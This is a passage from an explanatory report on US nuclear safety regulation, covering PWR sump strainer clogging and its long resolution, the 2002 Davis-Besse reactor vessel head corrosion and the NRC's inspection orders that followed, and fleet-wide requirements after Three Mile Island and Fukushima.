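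Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal research centre, modelled 69 cases, one for each operating PWR. Its parametric study varied factors such as break size and the amount of debris to see when the pumps would lose suction. In *Glass Half Full?*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2010) reported that the study rated pump failure "very likely" after a large break in 53 cases, or 77 per cent. He later told the Commission that pump failure was very likely at 25 plants and probable at another 12. He did not explain the difference, but the study rated small, medium and large breaks separately, so the lower figures may refer to smaller breaks.

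The NRC said the study could not be used to determine whether a particular plant was vulnerable, because the analysts lacked full data for many reactors and filled the gaps with generic values. Lochbaum therefore went further than the study supports when he treated its cases as actual plants. The study was still good evidence of a problem across the fleet. If most of a set of realistic cases fail, each licensee should have to show why its own plant would not.

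### The bulletin, the letter and the industry's method

On 9 June 2003 the NRC issued Bulletin 2003-01, which required each PWR licensee to confirm that its plant complied with the rule on long-term cooling or to describe compensatory measures. The NRC did not ask for a full analysis because no accepted method existed yet. It had reviewed and closed all the responses by December 2005.

The NRC then issued Generic Letter 2004-02 on 13 September 2004, asking licensees to evaluate how debris would affect recirculation and make any changes needed. Licensees had to respond in writing under 50.54(f). In the draft letter, the NRC stated that it intended no backfit, because it was checking compliance with an existing rule, and estimated an average burden of 1,000 hours per response.

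The draft identified dangers besides lost suction. Designers who expected half the strainer to stay clear had allowed for only a small pressure difference across it, so a fully covered strainer might collapse and release debris into the pumps. Debris could also block drains higher in the containment and keep water from reaching the sump.

NEI proposed a method for the evaluations in May 2004. The NRC approved it that December, but made several assumptions stricter. Some of the damage pressures for insulation came from tests with air jets. The staff lowered these pressures by 40 per cent because they thought a jet of steam and water might do more harm. NEI had assumed that sound paint would come off only within one pipe diameter of the break. The staff set a default of ten diameters, which makes the volume in which paint is assumed to come off 1,000 times as large. They also rejected NEI's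 assumption that large pieces of debris would never reach the sump.

All PWR licensees had replied by September 2005, and all except those of three recently modified plants had promised to change their strainers. South Texas, a two-reactor plant, replaced its 56-square-foot (5-square-metre) strainers with ones of 1,880 square feet (175 square metres). The two strainers at Virgil C. Summer in South Carolina now have 2,939 and 2,380 square feet, according to the NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station, Unit 1* (2021). Some licensees also replaced fibrous insulation with layers of reflective metal, whose debris is less likely to reach a strainer or block it.

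### Chemicals, and fibre in the core

The NRC and the industry tested what would happen in the hot, chemically treated water of a flooded sump. By August 2005 they had found that dissolved materials could form solids, which might clog a mat of fibres. In January 2006 the NRC sent licensees further results on the combination of phosphate and calcium. Many plants add phosphate to control the water's acidity, and calcium can dissolve out of some insulation. Licensees who had been sizing strainers for insulation and dirt now had to allow for these solids as well.

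Some fibre also passes through the strainer and can collect at the bottom of the fuel assemblies, where it obstructs the flow of water into the core. The NRC calls this an in-vessel effect. A larger strainer can make it worse, because the fibre forms a thinner or patchier mat that lets more of it through.

The NRC's *PWR Sump Performance* explains why these questions took so long to settle. Licensees could not fill a working plant's sump with debris and run the pumps, so they tested models elsewhere. They then had to show that the debris, the water and the order in which material arrived were similar enough to those in a real accident. If NRC staff rejected an assumption, the licensee might have to repeat the test.

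In one such dispute, several licensees relied on a vendor's tests to argue that a pipe break would damage less insulation. The NRC told the industry in March 2010 that the tests did not support this. The industry repeated the tests with a new method, which the staff found generally acceptable, but never formally submitted the results.

### Three ways to close the issue

In April 2010 industry representatives told the Commission that their changes had already solved the safety problem. They argued from leak-before-break that a large pipe was unlikely to rupture without warning. The staff refused to accept this for sumps, but the Commission asked for other ways to finish the work. In December 2012 it approved three:

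- **Option 1:** The licensee uses approved models and tests, and shows that less than 15 grams of fibre per fuel assembly would reach the core.
- **Option 2:** The licensee takes further measures against blockage and gets more time, either for new tests and analysis (2a) or to show that the remaining risk is small (2b).
- **Option 3:** The licensee uses approved models for the strainer and a risk analysis for the core.

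The limit in Option 1 allows about 2.9 kg of fibre in a core with 193 assemblies, so this option suited plants with little fibrous insulation. Most other plants chose Option 2. Point Beach in Wisconsin first chose Option 3 but later switched to Option 2.

### The South Texas pilot

South Texas had a great deal of fibrous insulation. Its operator had tested the new strainers assuming that a pipe break would destroy one common type of insulation within seven pipe diameters. The accepted distance then became 17 diameters, which makes the zone's volume about 14 times as large, so the test had used too little fibre. The operator proposed to show that the remaining risk was too small to justify replacing the insulation.

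*Generic Safety Issue 191*, by Billings, Kaspar and Kee, two of whom worked for the plant's operator, describes the project. At first the team tried to simulate the whole accident, including how debris moved, how it built up and how much pressure the water lost. The NRC staff doubted the formulas for pressure loss, and by 2014 it seemed the tests needed to settle the matter could take many years.

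The team then adopted a simpler method, called RoverD, for "risk over deterministic":

1. Take the amount of fine fibre that the strainer had handled in its test, about 192 pounds (87 kg).
2. At each of some 628 welds where a pipe might break, use a computer model to find the smallest break that would produce more than this.
3. Assume that any break at least that large will damage the core.
4. Add up the estimated frequencies of all such breaks.

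Breaks at 575 of the welds could not produce too much fibre, so only the other 53 contributed to the risk. They increased core damage frequency by 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or about one event in 6.7 million reactor-years. RoverD counted every badly overloaded strainer as a failure, so it did not require predictions of how such a strainer would behave. However, it relied on estimates of how often large pipes break, which depend heavily on expert judgement because such breaks are rare.

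The NRC approved the application in July 2017, after the company answered more than 390 formal questions. Billings and colleagues estimate that the approval spared workers a collective dose of 176 person-rem from replacing the insulation at both reactors, and saved about $43 million.

The formula that the NRC once used to rank generic issues gives a rough check on the argument about dose. Suppose that new insulation would remove the whole added risk at both reactors for 30 years, and that each accident would expose the public to 2.7 million person-rem, as in the earlier worked example:

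2 × 30 × 0.00000015 × 2,700,000 ≈ 24 person-rem

The workers would therefore receive about seven times the dose that the public avoided. The cost would be about $1.8 million per person-rem averted, compared with the NRC's old limit of $2,000. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of the new insulation, since many core-damage accidents would release much less radiation than it assumes. If large breaks were more than about seven times as frequent as the experts believed, the public would avoid more dose than the workers received, but the cost would still be far above the old limit.

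This calculation concerns the risk that remained after the company had made the strainers more than 30 times as large, so it does not show that the original 56-square-foot strainers were acceptable.

### Closing the issue before the letter

The NRC closed Issue 191 on 23 July 2019. It reasoned that all affected licensees had installed larger strainers and that engineers now understood the technical questions well. But each licensee still had to satisfy the NRC that its own plant complied, so Generic Letter 2004-02 stayed open for many plants. The NRC closed the letter for Virgil C. Summer on 24 September 2021, more than 16 years after the licensee's first reply.

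The plant-by-plant record in the NRC's account of Issue 191 dates from about 2019. It gives the following position, leaving aside plants that had closed or announced plans to close:

| Position in about 2019 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Letter closed under Option 1 | 19 |
| Letter closed under Option 2b (South Texas) | 2 |
| Only in-vessel effects still open | 20 |
| Other reactors without a closing letter | 11 |

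These figures are minimum counts of open cases, because the record gives no status for several plants, including Vogtle and Davis-Besse. The total has since fallen, as the letter to Summer shows, so 31 is not a current count.

The NRC also excused some plants, including Palisades in February 2017, from further action because their owners intended to close them. Palisades is now preparing to restart, so that reason no longer applies and the condition of its sump matters again.

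### Was the delay justified?

Lochbaum pointed out in April 2010 that the NRC still had questions about 34 of the 69 PWRs, 31 years after it told President Carter about the problem. He accused the agency of letting reactors run for decades on a promise of later repairs. Other repairs under the programme were also slow.

The NRC replied that the worst pipe breaks were very unlikely and that licensees had already enlarged their strainers and taken other precautions. According to the NRC's *Resolution Schedule*, it would act at once against any plant its reviews showed to be unsafe. NRC inspectors checked that licensees had made the promised changes, and headquarters staff were to judge whether those changes were adequate.

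The NRC's case is fairly strong for the years after licensees installed the new strainers. Most of the later work concerned proof, and the remaining risk at South Texas turned out to be small. The case is much weaker for the years before the installation. The agency asked BWR licensees for interim measures in February 1994 but did not ask PWR licensees for comparable ones until June 2003. Training operators and finding other sources of water would not have required the long research that delayed the permanent repairs.

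Lochbaum broadly supported the staff's plan in September 2010. In *UCS presentation to NRC Commission on PWR containment sump problem resolution options*, he objected mainly to the industry's request to do nothing more. He also recommended that the NRC consider unresolved sump problems when it made other decisions based on a plant's risk. This matters for plants such as Davis-Besse, whose pumps, according to Lochbaum, would very likely have failed after a large break. Its operators would have needed the sump if the corroded vessel head had given way before workers found the cavity in 2002.

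## The Davis-Besse vessel head and the inspection orders

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel head of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. The industry and the NRC had considered such corrosion nine years earlier and concluded that plant staff would notice a leak before it did much damage.

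### The nozzles and the acid

The head at Davis-Besse is a steel cap 18 feet (5.5 metres) across that weighs 80 tons. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through it and guide the control rods. NRC's *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001) describes the 69 nozzles at Oconee 3, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. They are about five feet long and four inches (10 cm) across, and are made of Alloy 600, the nickel alloy that cracked in steam generators. The manufacturer chilled each nozzle to shrink it, slid it into its hole and let it expand until it fitted tightly. Welders then joined it to the inside of the head.

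If a crack goes through the nozzle or its weld, coolant can enter the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head and rise to the outer surface. An axial crack, which runs along the nozzle, mainly causes a leak. A circumferential crack, which runs around the nozzle, is more dangerous. If it goes far enough, the pressure inside the vessel may eject the nozzle, which would cause a loss-of-coolant accident.

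Escaping coolant usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which hardly corrode steel. But if the surface stays wet, evaporation concentrates the acid. In tests that Westinghouse reported in 1987, acid solutions corroded carbon steel at about 0.4 inches (10 mm) a month. Two licensees found significant corrosion on their vessel heads that year. In 1988 the NRC sent PWR licensees a generic letter about programmes to control boric acid corrosion.

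### The judgement of 1993

The first cracked head nozzle was found in 1991 at Bugey 3 in France. The American owners groups analysed the danger and concluded that it was not an immediate safety concern. They reasoned that most cracks would be axial, that a cracked nozzle would leak a good deal of coolant before it failed, and that staff would see the leak on regular inspections before the head lost much metal. The NRC agreed with their conclusion on 19 November 1993.

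The NRC reserved judgement on circumferential cracks and encouraged the industry to install more sensitive leak detectors. According to the NRC (2002), PWR licensees had not installed them by the time of the Davis-Besse discovery. The agency also accepted the industry's case without checking some of its main assumptions, including those about how well licensees carried out their acid control programmes.

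The assumption about leak size was the weakest. Technical specifications typically allowed a plant to leak up to one gallon (3.8 litres) a minute from unknown sources. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of that limit. Tests had shown that leaks too small for plant instruments to measure could corrode steel by about four inches (10 cm) a year, but few of the NRC's staff knew of the results.

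France and Japan were more cautious. According to GAO, French regulators required extensive nozzle inspections at every refuelling outage, and plant operators decided to replace the heads instead. In Japan, companies replaced the heads they considered most susceptible before any cracks had appeared. In 1997 the NRC sent licensees another generic letter, asking how they planned to inspect their nozzles. It reviewed the answers, decided that existing inspections were sufficient and took no further action until 2001.

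### Oconee and Bulletin 2001-01

In February 2001, Duke Energy's inspectors found small deposits of boric acid, each less than a cubic inch (16 cubic centimetres), around nine nozzles at Oconee 3. The deposits were visible only because workers had cleaned the head at the previous outage. While repairing the nozzles, workers discovered that two had cracks extending 165 degrees around their circumference. Ultrasonic tests had already detected signs of these cracks, but the company had dismissed the signs as harmless surface cracking. EPRI counts three leaking nozzles with circumferential cracks at Oconee 3 and one at Oconee 2.

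The discovery undermined the 1993 argument, because the cracks ran in the more dangerous direction and had left hardly any deposit. Many other PWRs had tighter nozzle fits than Oconee, so their leaks might leave no deposit at all. The industry's method of predicting which plants' nozzles would crack first also looked doubtful. The nozzles at Arkansas Nuclear One 1 had already cracked, although the method had placed that reactor more than 15 years of full-power operation behind the most susceptible plant.

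The NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01 on 3 August 2001. It ranked reactors by how much longer they would have to run to match the condition of Oconee 3, allowing for temperature. Licensees were to inspect the nozzles by 31 December if a reactor had already cracked or was within five years of Oconee 3's condition. Reactors more than 30 years away needed no extra inspection for the time being. Licensees had to reply under 50.54(f), and one that did not plan to inspect by the deadline could explain why its reactor was safe to run longer.

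GAO puts 12 reactors in the two most urgent groups, while Nuclear Engineering International reported 13. In the magazine's early count, licensees had found and repaired cracks at four of the 13, found none at seven, and not yet inspected Davis-Besse or Michigan's Cook 2. The owner of Cook 2 proposed to inspect it in mid-January, and the NRC agreed because the reactor had been shut down for about a month that autumn.

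### The drafted order and the compromise

FirstEnergy wanted to inspect Davis-Besse in April 2002, after a refuelling shutdown planned for 31 March. The NRC's staff suspected that the reactor was already leaking. The other six Babcock & Wilcox reactors all had cracked nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's technical specifications prohibited any leakage through the wall of the reactor's pressure boundary and required a shutdown within 36 hours if the company found any.

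But the NRC decided that it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on this ground, and nobody could get that proof while the reactor was running. GAO called this a "Catch-22". The staff therefore drafted an order on the broader ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition.

The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding on a shutdown, so the staff used its guidance for approving changes to licences. That guidance sets out five principles: compliance with current requirements, several layers of protection, adequate safety margins, little added risk and continued monitoring. In mid-September 2001 the staff judged that Davis-Besse met only the first. By late November they doubted that it complied with current requirements.

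At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft order had gone to the commissioners and asked what the company could do to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 °F (318 to 314 °C) and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. Some staff were uneasy, but none told managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle. The NRC accepted the offer within days.

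These measures offered little extra protection. One NRC official called them "window dressing" because such a small drop in temperature would barely affect the cracks in seven weeks. The staff saw real value in an operator dedicated to emergency cooling, but learned only later that FirstEnergy planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

### The risk estimate and its critics

The NRC estimated the frequency of a nozzle failure that would cause a loss-of-coolant accident at 0.02 per year, or one in 50 years. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the core, 0.0027 or about one in 370. Multiplying them gives the added core damage frequency:

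0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year, or about one in 18,500

Seven weeks is about a tenth of a year, and the NRC rounded the result slightly:

0.000054 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000005, or about one in 200,000

NRC officials considered a risk this small acceptable for a short period and said they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. In a later assessment, the agency also cited the small size of cracks at similar plants and preliminary estimates of how fast they grew. It argued that seven more weeks would not make the cracks appreciably larger.

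GAO hired three nuclear engineering professors to review the calculation. They objected that the added risk exceeded the NRC's limits. Under the guidance the staff had borrowed, the agency would generally not approve a change that raised core damage frequency by more than one in 100,000 per year. The estimated increase at Davis-Besse was more than five times that limit and about equal to the plant's estimated risk from all other causes combined.

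The NRC replied that the elevated risk lasted only seven weeks and averaged about one in 200,000 over a full year, within the range it would consider. The professors compared this to excusing a driver for going 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time because the car is in the garage the rest of the time. GAO found no sign that the NRC had used this average before February 2004, more than two years after the decision.

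As the NRC argued, a brief risk is less serious than a permanent one of the same intensity. But a separate NRC guide already covered temporary relaxations of technical specifications, and set the limit for added probability at one in 2 million. The estimate for Davis-Besse was ten times that limit. The NRC did not consider the guide directly relevant, although one of the officials involved had cited it to GAO.

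The NRC had also not calculated the uncertainty of its estimate, which the professors thought so large that the figure was of questionable value. The staff had considered only circumferential cracks that could eject a nozzle, and left out corrosion of the head. The cracks workers later found were consistent with the staff's analysis, but the greatest danger came from corrosion, which the NRC had judged unlikely in 1993.

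Davis-Besse's sump strainer was another reason for doubt, because the estimate of one in 370 was based on the assumption that emergency cooling would almost always work. If debris had even a one in ten chance of clogging the strainer after a nozzle failure, and the clogging led to core damage, the estimate would be nearly 40 times as high.

GAO did not necessarily disagree with the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time. But it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting at which it decided. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its assessment until December 2002, a year after the decision, and even then did not explain how the plant had met each of the five principles. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC denied this, and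 GAO found no records that settled the matter.

The NRC also told GAO that it had to rely on licensees for complete and accurate information. This defence has some force, because FirstEnergy later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's safety. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects to defer prosecution, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). A jury convicted two of the three people charged, and those two received probation and fines of $7,500 and $4,500. But the false statements do not explain why the NRC departed from its own risk limits or kept such poor records.

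### The cavity

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found axial cracks through the walls of three nozzles near the top of the head. On 6 March workers stopped repairing one of them, nozzle 3, because their machine was working abnormally. When they withdrew the machine, the nozzle tipped over and rested against the nozzle next to it, which could not have happened if the steel around it had been sound.

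Workers removed about 900 pounds (410 kg) of boric acid, and on 8 March they saw a cavity beside the nozzle. (The NRC dates the discovery to 5 March in one account and 7 March in another.) The hole was about the size of a pineapple, with an area of 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 square centimetres). It went through all 6.63 inches (17 cm) of the carbon steel to the stainless steel lining.

The NRC digest gives the lining's thickness as about three-eighths of an inch (9.5 mm), while GAO puts it at less than a third of an inch. The lining was not designed to contain the coolant's pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

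In May 2004 the NRC released preliminary estimates that the reactor could have run for 2 to 13 months after 16 February before the head failed. It cautioned that the network of cracks in the lining and the rates of cracking and corrosion were uncertain. FirstEnergy had wanted to keep running until 31 March, about six weeks longer, which would have used up most of the two months in the lowest estimate.

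An inspection in December would have found the cavity seven weeks earlier but would not have prevented it. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had continued undetected for at least four years.

### Signs that people had seen

Evidence of a leak had accumulated throughout those years. Until mid-1998, leakage from unknown sources at Davis-Besse was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. It then rose as high as 0.8 gallons, mainly because of a faulty relief valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, leakage stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute. This was several times the earlier level but far below the one-gallon limit, so the NRC did not pursue it.

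Boric acid also spread through the containment. Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers before 1998, but cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The radiation monitors' filters normally lasted a month, but they clogged repeatedly and collected rust particles. FirstEnergy treated the cleaning as routine maintenance. NRC inspectors noted the company's efforts to find the cause in 1999 and described the problem as a "distraction to plant personnel".

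The company's staff could see little of the head because they inspected and cleaned it through openings of five by seven inches (13 by 18 cm). The company put off improving access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 refuelling outage he showed an NRC resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head. The inspector did not remember the photographs but said he would not have thought them significant at the time.

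The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so its managers gave less attention to Davis-Besse than to troubled plants in the same region. In 1999 the agency had closed the office that analysed operating experience from all plants and divided its work among other offices. However, GAO notes that this office had not identified boric acid corrosion or nozzle cracking as a priority.

### The task force

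The NRC appointed a task force of staff who had not overseen Davis-Besse. The NRC published its main findings in October 2002. The task force concluded that the event was preventable and gave three reasons why nobody had prevented it:

- The NRC, the company and the industry had not learned enough from earlier leaks and corrosion.
- FirstEnergy had not given safety problems the attention they needed.
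- The NRC had not put together what it already knew about the plant.

According to the task force, none of the NRC's generic issues had dealt directly with nozzle cracking or boric acid corrosion. One, which the agency closed in 1991, had partly concerned acid damage to bolts and other fasteners.

The task force made 51 recommendations. Many called for better inspection guidance and training, and others for stricter leakage limits and a better system for learning from events at other plants. The task force also wanted the NRC to check whether licensees had done what they promised in response to generic letters, bulletins and resolved generic issues. Senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. They rejected proposals to study how cost influenced licensees' repair decisions and to review important industry reports that nobody had formally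 submitted to the agency.

By GAO's count, the NRC had completed 21 of the recommendations by March 2004. It had indefinitely postponed one, which called for better ways of estimating the risk from gradual damage to parts such as vessel heads. The NRC's Davis-Besse calculation had left out this risk.

GAO thought that the task force had missed two problems: the NRC lacked guidance on shutdowns, and it did not directly assess safety culture, meaning the priority that a company's managers and staff give to safety. The NRC replied that its guidance was sufficient and that judging a company's culture was subjective and would draw the agency into management. It later moved towards GAO's position on safety culture. The NRC says that it identified a weak safety culture as a root cause of the event and changed its inspections and assessments to detect such weaknesses.

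Davis-Besse received permission to restart in March 2004. The two-year shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, more than half of it for replacement electricity.

### From bulletins to an order

The NRC had to find out quickly whether other vessel heads were corroding. On 18 March 2002 it issued Bulletin 2002-01, which asked all PWR licensees what condition their heads were in, how they inspected and maintained them, and how they controlled boric acid. The NRC said that licensees unable to supply the information on time had to explain why under 10 CFR 50.54(f).

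The NRC followed with Bulletin 2002-02 on 9 August. The agency now doubted that visual inspection was enough and asked whether licensees would add tests that could find cracks before they leaked. Most licensees described their plans for the next refuelling outage, but many gave no long-term plan and said they would follow industry guidance that was still being written. Inspections in late 2002 found more leaks and cracks, and some licensees decided to replace their vessel heads.

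The existing rules relied on an engineering code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which required only a visual check for leaks on or around the insulation covering the head. A licensee could therefore meet the code while a small leak continued under the insulation. Revising the code and the NRC's regulations would take several years.

On 11 February 2003 the NRC issued Order EA-03-009, which was binding, took effect immediately and imposed the agency's own inspection requirements on all PWRs. NRC's *In the Matter of* (2003) explains that licensees' voluntary actions were adequate for the next few operating cycles, but the agency could not rely on them for the whole time it would take to prepare new rules.

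### Effective degradation years

The order based each plant's inspections on a figure called effective degradation years (EDY). This is the time a head has spent at full power, adjusted for temperature in the same way as the formula for when steam generator tubes start to crack:

EDY = t × e^[−(Q/R)(1/T − 1/T₀)]

- t is the operating time in years at full power.
- T is the temperature of the head.
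- T₀ is the reference temperature, 600 °F (316 °C).
- Q is again the activation energy, here 50 kilocalories per mole, and R the gas constant.

The formula uses absolute temperatures, which are the Fahrenheit figures plus 459.67. If a head has run at several temperatures, the licensee does the calculation for each period and adds the results.

Take two heads that have each run for 20 full-power years, one at 580 °F (304 °C) and one at 600 °F. The results are:

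580 °F: 20 × e^(−0.82) ≈ 20 × 0.44 ≈ 8.8 EDY

600 °F: 20 × e^0 = 20 EDY

The hotter head has aged more than twice as much, although it was only 20 °F hotter. A third head at 560 °F (293 °C) would have reached just 3.7 EDY. These three heads fall into different classes:

| Class | EDY | Examine the bare metal of the whole head | Test all nozzles for cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | More than 12, or any stress corrosion cracks found in a nozzle or its weld | Every refuelling outage | Every refuelling outage |
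| Moderate | 8 to 12 | At least every second outage | At least every second outage |
| Low | Less than 8 | Every third outage or five years, whichever comes first | Once within five years, then every fourth outage or seven years, whichever comes first |

Plants in the Moderate class also had to carry out at least one of the two inspections at every outage. An uncracked head at 600 °F would enter the High class after 12 years, and one at 580 °F after about 27.

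The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of FirstEnergy's offer to lower the temperature at Davis-Besse from 605 to 598 °F. The change would have slowed the formation of new cracks by about a quarter, reducing the nozzles' ageing over seven weeks by less than two weeks. The formula does not describe how fast existing cracks grow.

EDY was a simple guide that left out important causes of cracking, including differences in stress and in the quality of the metal and welds. NRC's *Susceptibility Model Critique* (2003) recommended considering stress analysis, laboratory results and evidence from discarded heads along with the formula. The order partly compensated for these gaps by placing any cracked head in the High class regardless of its EDY and by requiring even plants in the Low class to test their nozzles.

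The order also addressed the mistake at Davis-Besse, where staff had blamed the deposits on harmless leaks from joints above the head. It required licensees to look for boric acid leaks from parts above the head at every refuelling outage. If they found deposits on the head or its insulation, whatever the source, they had to inspect the affected area before restarting.

### The permanent rule, new heads and the cracks of 2010

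The NRC revised the order in February 2004, according to the NRC's *References*. It also worked with ASME on long-term inspection requirements, which became Code Case N-729-1. The NRC could make these requirements permanent and withdraw the order by writing them into 10 CFR 50.55a, its regulation on engineering codes.

A licensee could reduce its inspections by replacing the head. The order based effective degradation years (EDY) on the head in service, so a new head started from zero. A plant that kept a cracked head had to inspect it fully at every outage. FirstEnergy spent $47 million on the new head for Davis-Besse, a small part of the cost of the plant's two-year shutdown.

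A new head solves the problem only if its nozzles resist cracking better than the old ones. The replacement at Davis-Besse also had Alloy 600 nozzles, and in 2010, after about six years of use, staff found cracks in them during an NRC-required inspection. Six years of continuous operation at 605 °F would amount to about 7.3 EDY, so the formula alone would still have put the head in the Low class. According to the NRC, without the inspection the cracking could have led to a situation like that of 2002.

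## Fleet-wide requirements after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant had a mishap that closely resembled the start of the Three Mile Island accident. Its operators recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to operators at similar plants. After the core of Three Mile Island 2 partly melted in March 1979, the NRC required changes at every US reactor, and it did so again after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

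### The stuck valve

On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse lost feedwater and the pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened, as it should have, but stuck open. As steam escaped, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The boiling pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its gauge showed a rising level.

The operators had learned in training that a high level in the pressurizer meant too much coolant, so they shut off the emergency pumps while the reactor was still losing water. About 20 minutes later they realised that the valve was open and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was new and running at only 9 per cent power, so its fuel gave off little heat and suffered no damage.

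Babcock & Wilcox had built both this reactor and Three Mile Island 2. In February 1978 one of its engineers urged the company to warn operators not to shut off the pumps in such circumstances. The company had not sent the warning when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island 13 months later.

This time the reactor was close to full power. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency pumps, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve. About half the core melted. The containment held most of the radioactive material, and the estimated doses to people nearby were small.

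Operators at other plants had learned the same mistaken rule about the pressurizer, so it was a shared defect, whereas the sticking valve might have been a problem at only one plant.

### The Action Plan

In 1980 the NRC staff collected their proposals in an Action Plan, NUREG-0660, which contained several hundred items if each sub-item counts separately. The Commission approved some of these for use at reactors. The NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), known as NUREG-0737, sent the approved items to licensees that November with schedules and technical explanations. Three of them show the range:

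- Licensees had to give operators a reliable indication of whether relief and safety valves were actually open.
- They had to install a display that brought together the main signs of the reactor's condition. More than 100 alarms had gone off early in the accident, and operators could not tell which ones mattered. The NRC's *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements. Requirements for emergency response capability* later gave more detail on these displays and on reviews of control room design.
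- They needed procedures for checking that staff had carried out operating tasks correctly, an item listed in the NRC's *Task I.C*. At Three Mile Island, closed valves had kept emergency feedwater from the steam generators for the first eight minutes.

Other items were much simpler. According to the NRC's *Task II.K*, operating plants had to set up continuous communication channels and meet a one-hour notification requirement. They also had to tell operating and maintenance staff about the mistakes that led to the Three Mile Island accident, which was roughly the warning the Babcock & Wilcox engineer had wanted to send.

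Licensees could brief their staff within weeks, but control room reviews and new displays took years, and some plants were still finishing them around the end of the 1980s. The total cost is hard to establish because plants often did this work alongside other modifications. The NRC later ranked many of the remaining items by risk and cost, using the method that grew out of the Action Plan. The NRC's *Table II* records each item's outcome, with separate codes for items that NUREG-0737 made mandatory and items that the staff dropped.

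### The industry's own institute

The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse would reach everyone who needed it. INPO collects reports of events at its members' plants, looks for those that could happen elsewhere, and sends out recommendations. It also sends teams, which include staff from other companies, to evaluate each plant. The companies have a strong reason to cooperate because an accident at one plant can damage the prospects of all the others.

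INPO keeps most of its evaluations confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly but prevents outsiders from judging how well the system works. The institute gave companies a way to share and follow up lessons that had no equivalent before 1979, but they still had to recognise when a report applied to them. More than 22 years after INPO was founded, the corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse showed that companies could still miss such lessons.

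### The twelve recommendations after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. According to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), 11 reactors at four sites shut down automatically. A tsunami estimated at more than 14 metres (46 feet) then hit the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. The earthquake and tsunami disabled most of the plant's electrical power. Without adequate cooling, the three reactors that had been running melted down.

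The NRC appointed a task force of senior staff, which reported on 12 July 2011. It found no imminent danger at American plants but made twelve recommendations:

1. Create a more coherent set of rules for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand.
2. Have licensees re-evaluate earthquake and flood hazards, and improve protection where necessary.
3. Study fires and floods caused by earthquakes.
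4. Prepare plants better for a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power.
5. Require reliable vents at BWRs with Mark I and Mark II containments, two older General Electric designs.
6. Study how to control hydrogen.
7. Improve the instruments and emergency water supply for spent fuel pools.
8. Strengthen and combine the separate sets of emergency procedures.
9. Plan for long blackouts and for accidents at several reactors on one site.
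10. Study further emergency planning for such accidents, including who would be in command.
11. Study decision-making, radiation monitoring and public education.
12. Give more weight in NRC oversight to defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection.

The staff sorted the work into three tiers. Tier 1 contained the measures with the greatest safety benefit that could start without unnecessary delay. Tier 2 measures needed more technical assessment or specialists who were not yet available, and Tier 3 measures needed longer study or depended on other work.

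### The orders of March 2012

On 12 March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident began, the NRC issued three orders. The first required every plant to be able to cool its reactor core and spent fuel, and protect its containment, for an indefinite period without its installed alternating-current power. The industry's solution, FLEX, has three stages. Operators begin with installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then bring in portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and finally receive more equipment from depots in Memphis and Phoenix.

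The second order required reliable vents at BWRs with Mark I and Mark II containments. Operators open these vents to release steam before the pressure breaks the containment, but operators at Fukushima struggled to open them without power. In 2013 the NRC replaced this order with one requiring vents that would also work after the core had melted.

The third order required instruments that show the water level in each spent fuel pool. During the Fukushima accident, officials feared that one pool had lost its water, and only later learned that the fuel was still covered. With better instruments, they could have seen that other problems were more urgent. The Commission exempted this order from the usual backfit test.

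Most of the safety improvements were in place by the end of 2016, according to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the Commission's record of its decision on the later rule. Industry estimates put the total cost at several billion dollars.

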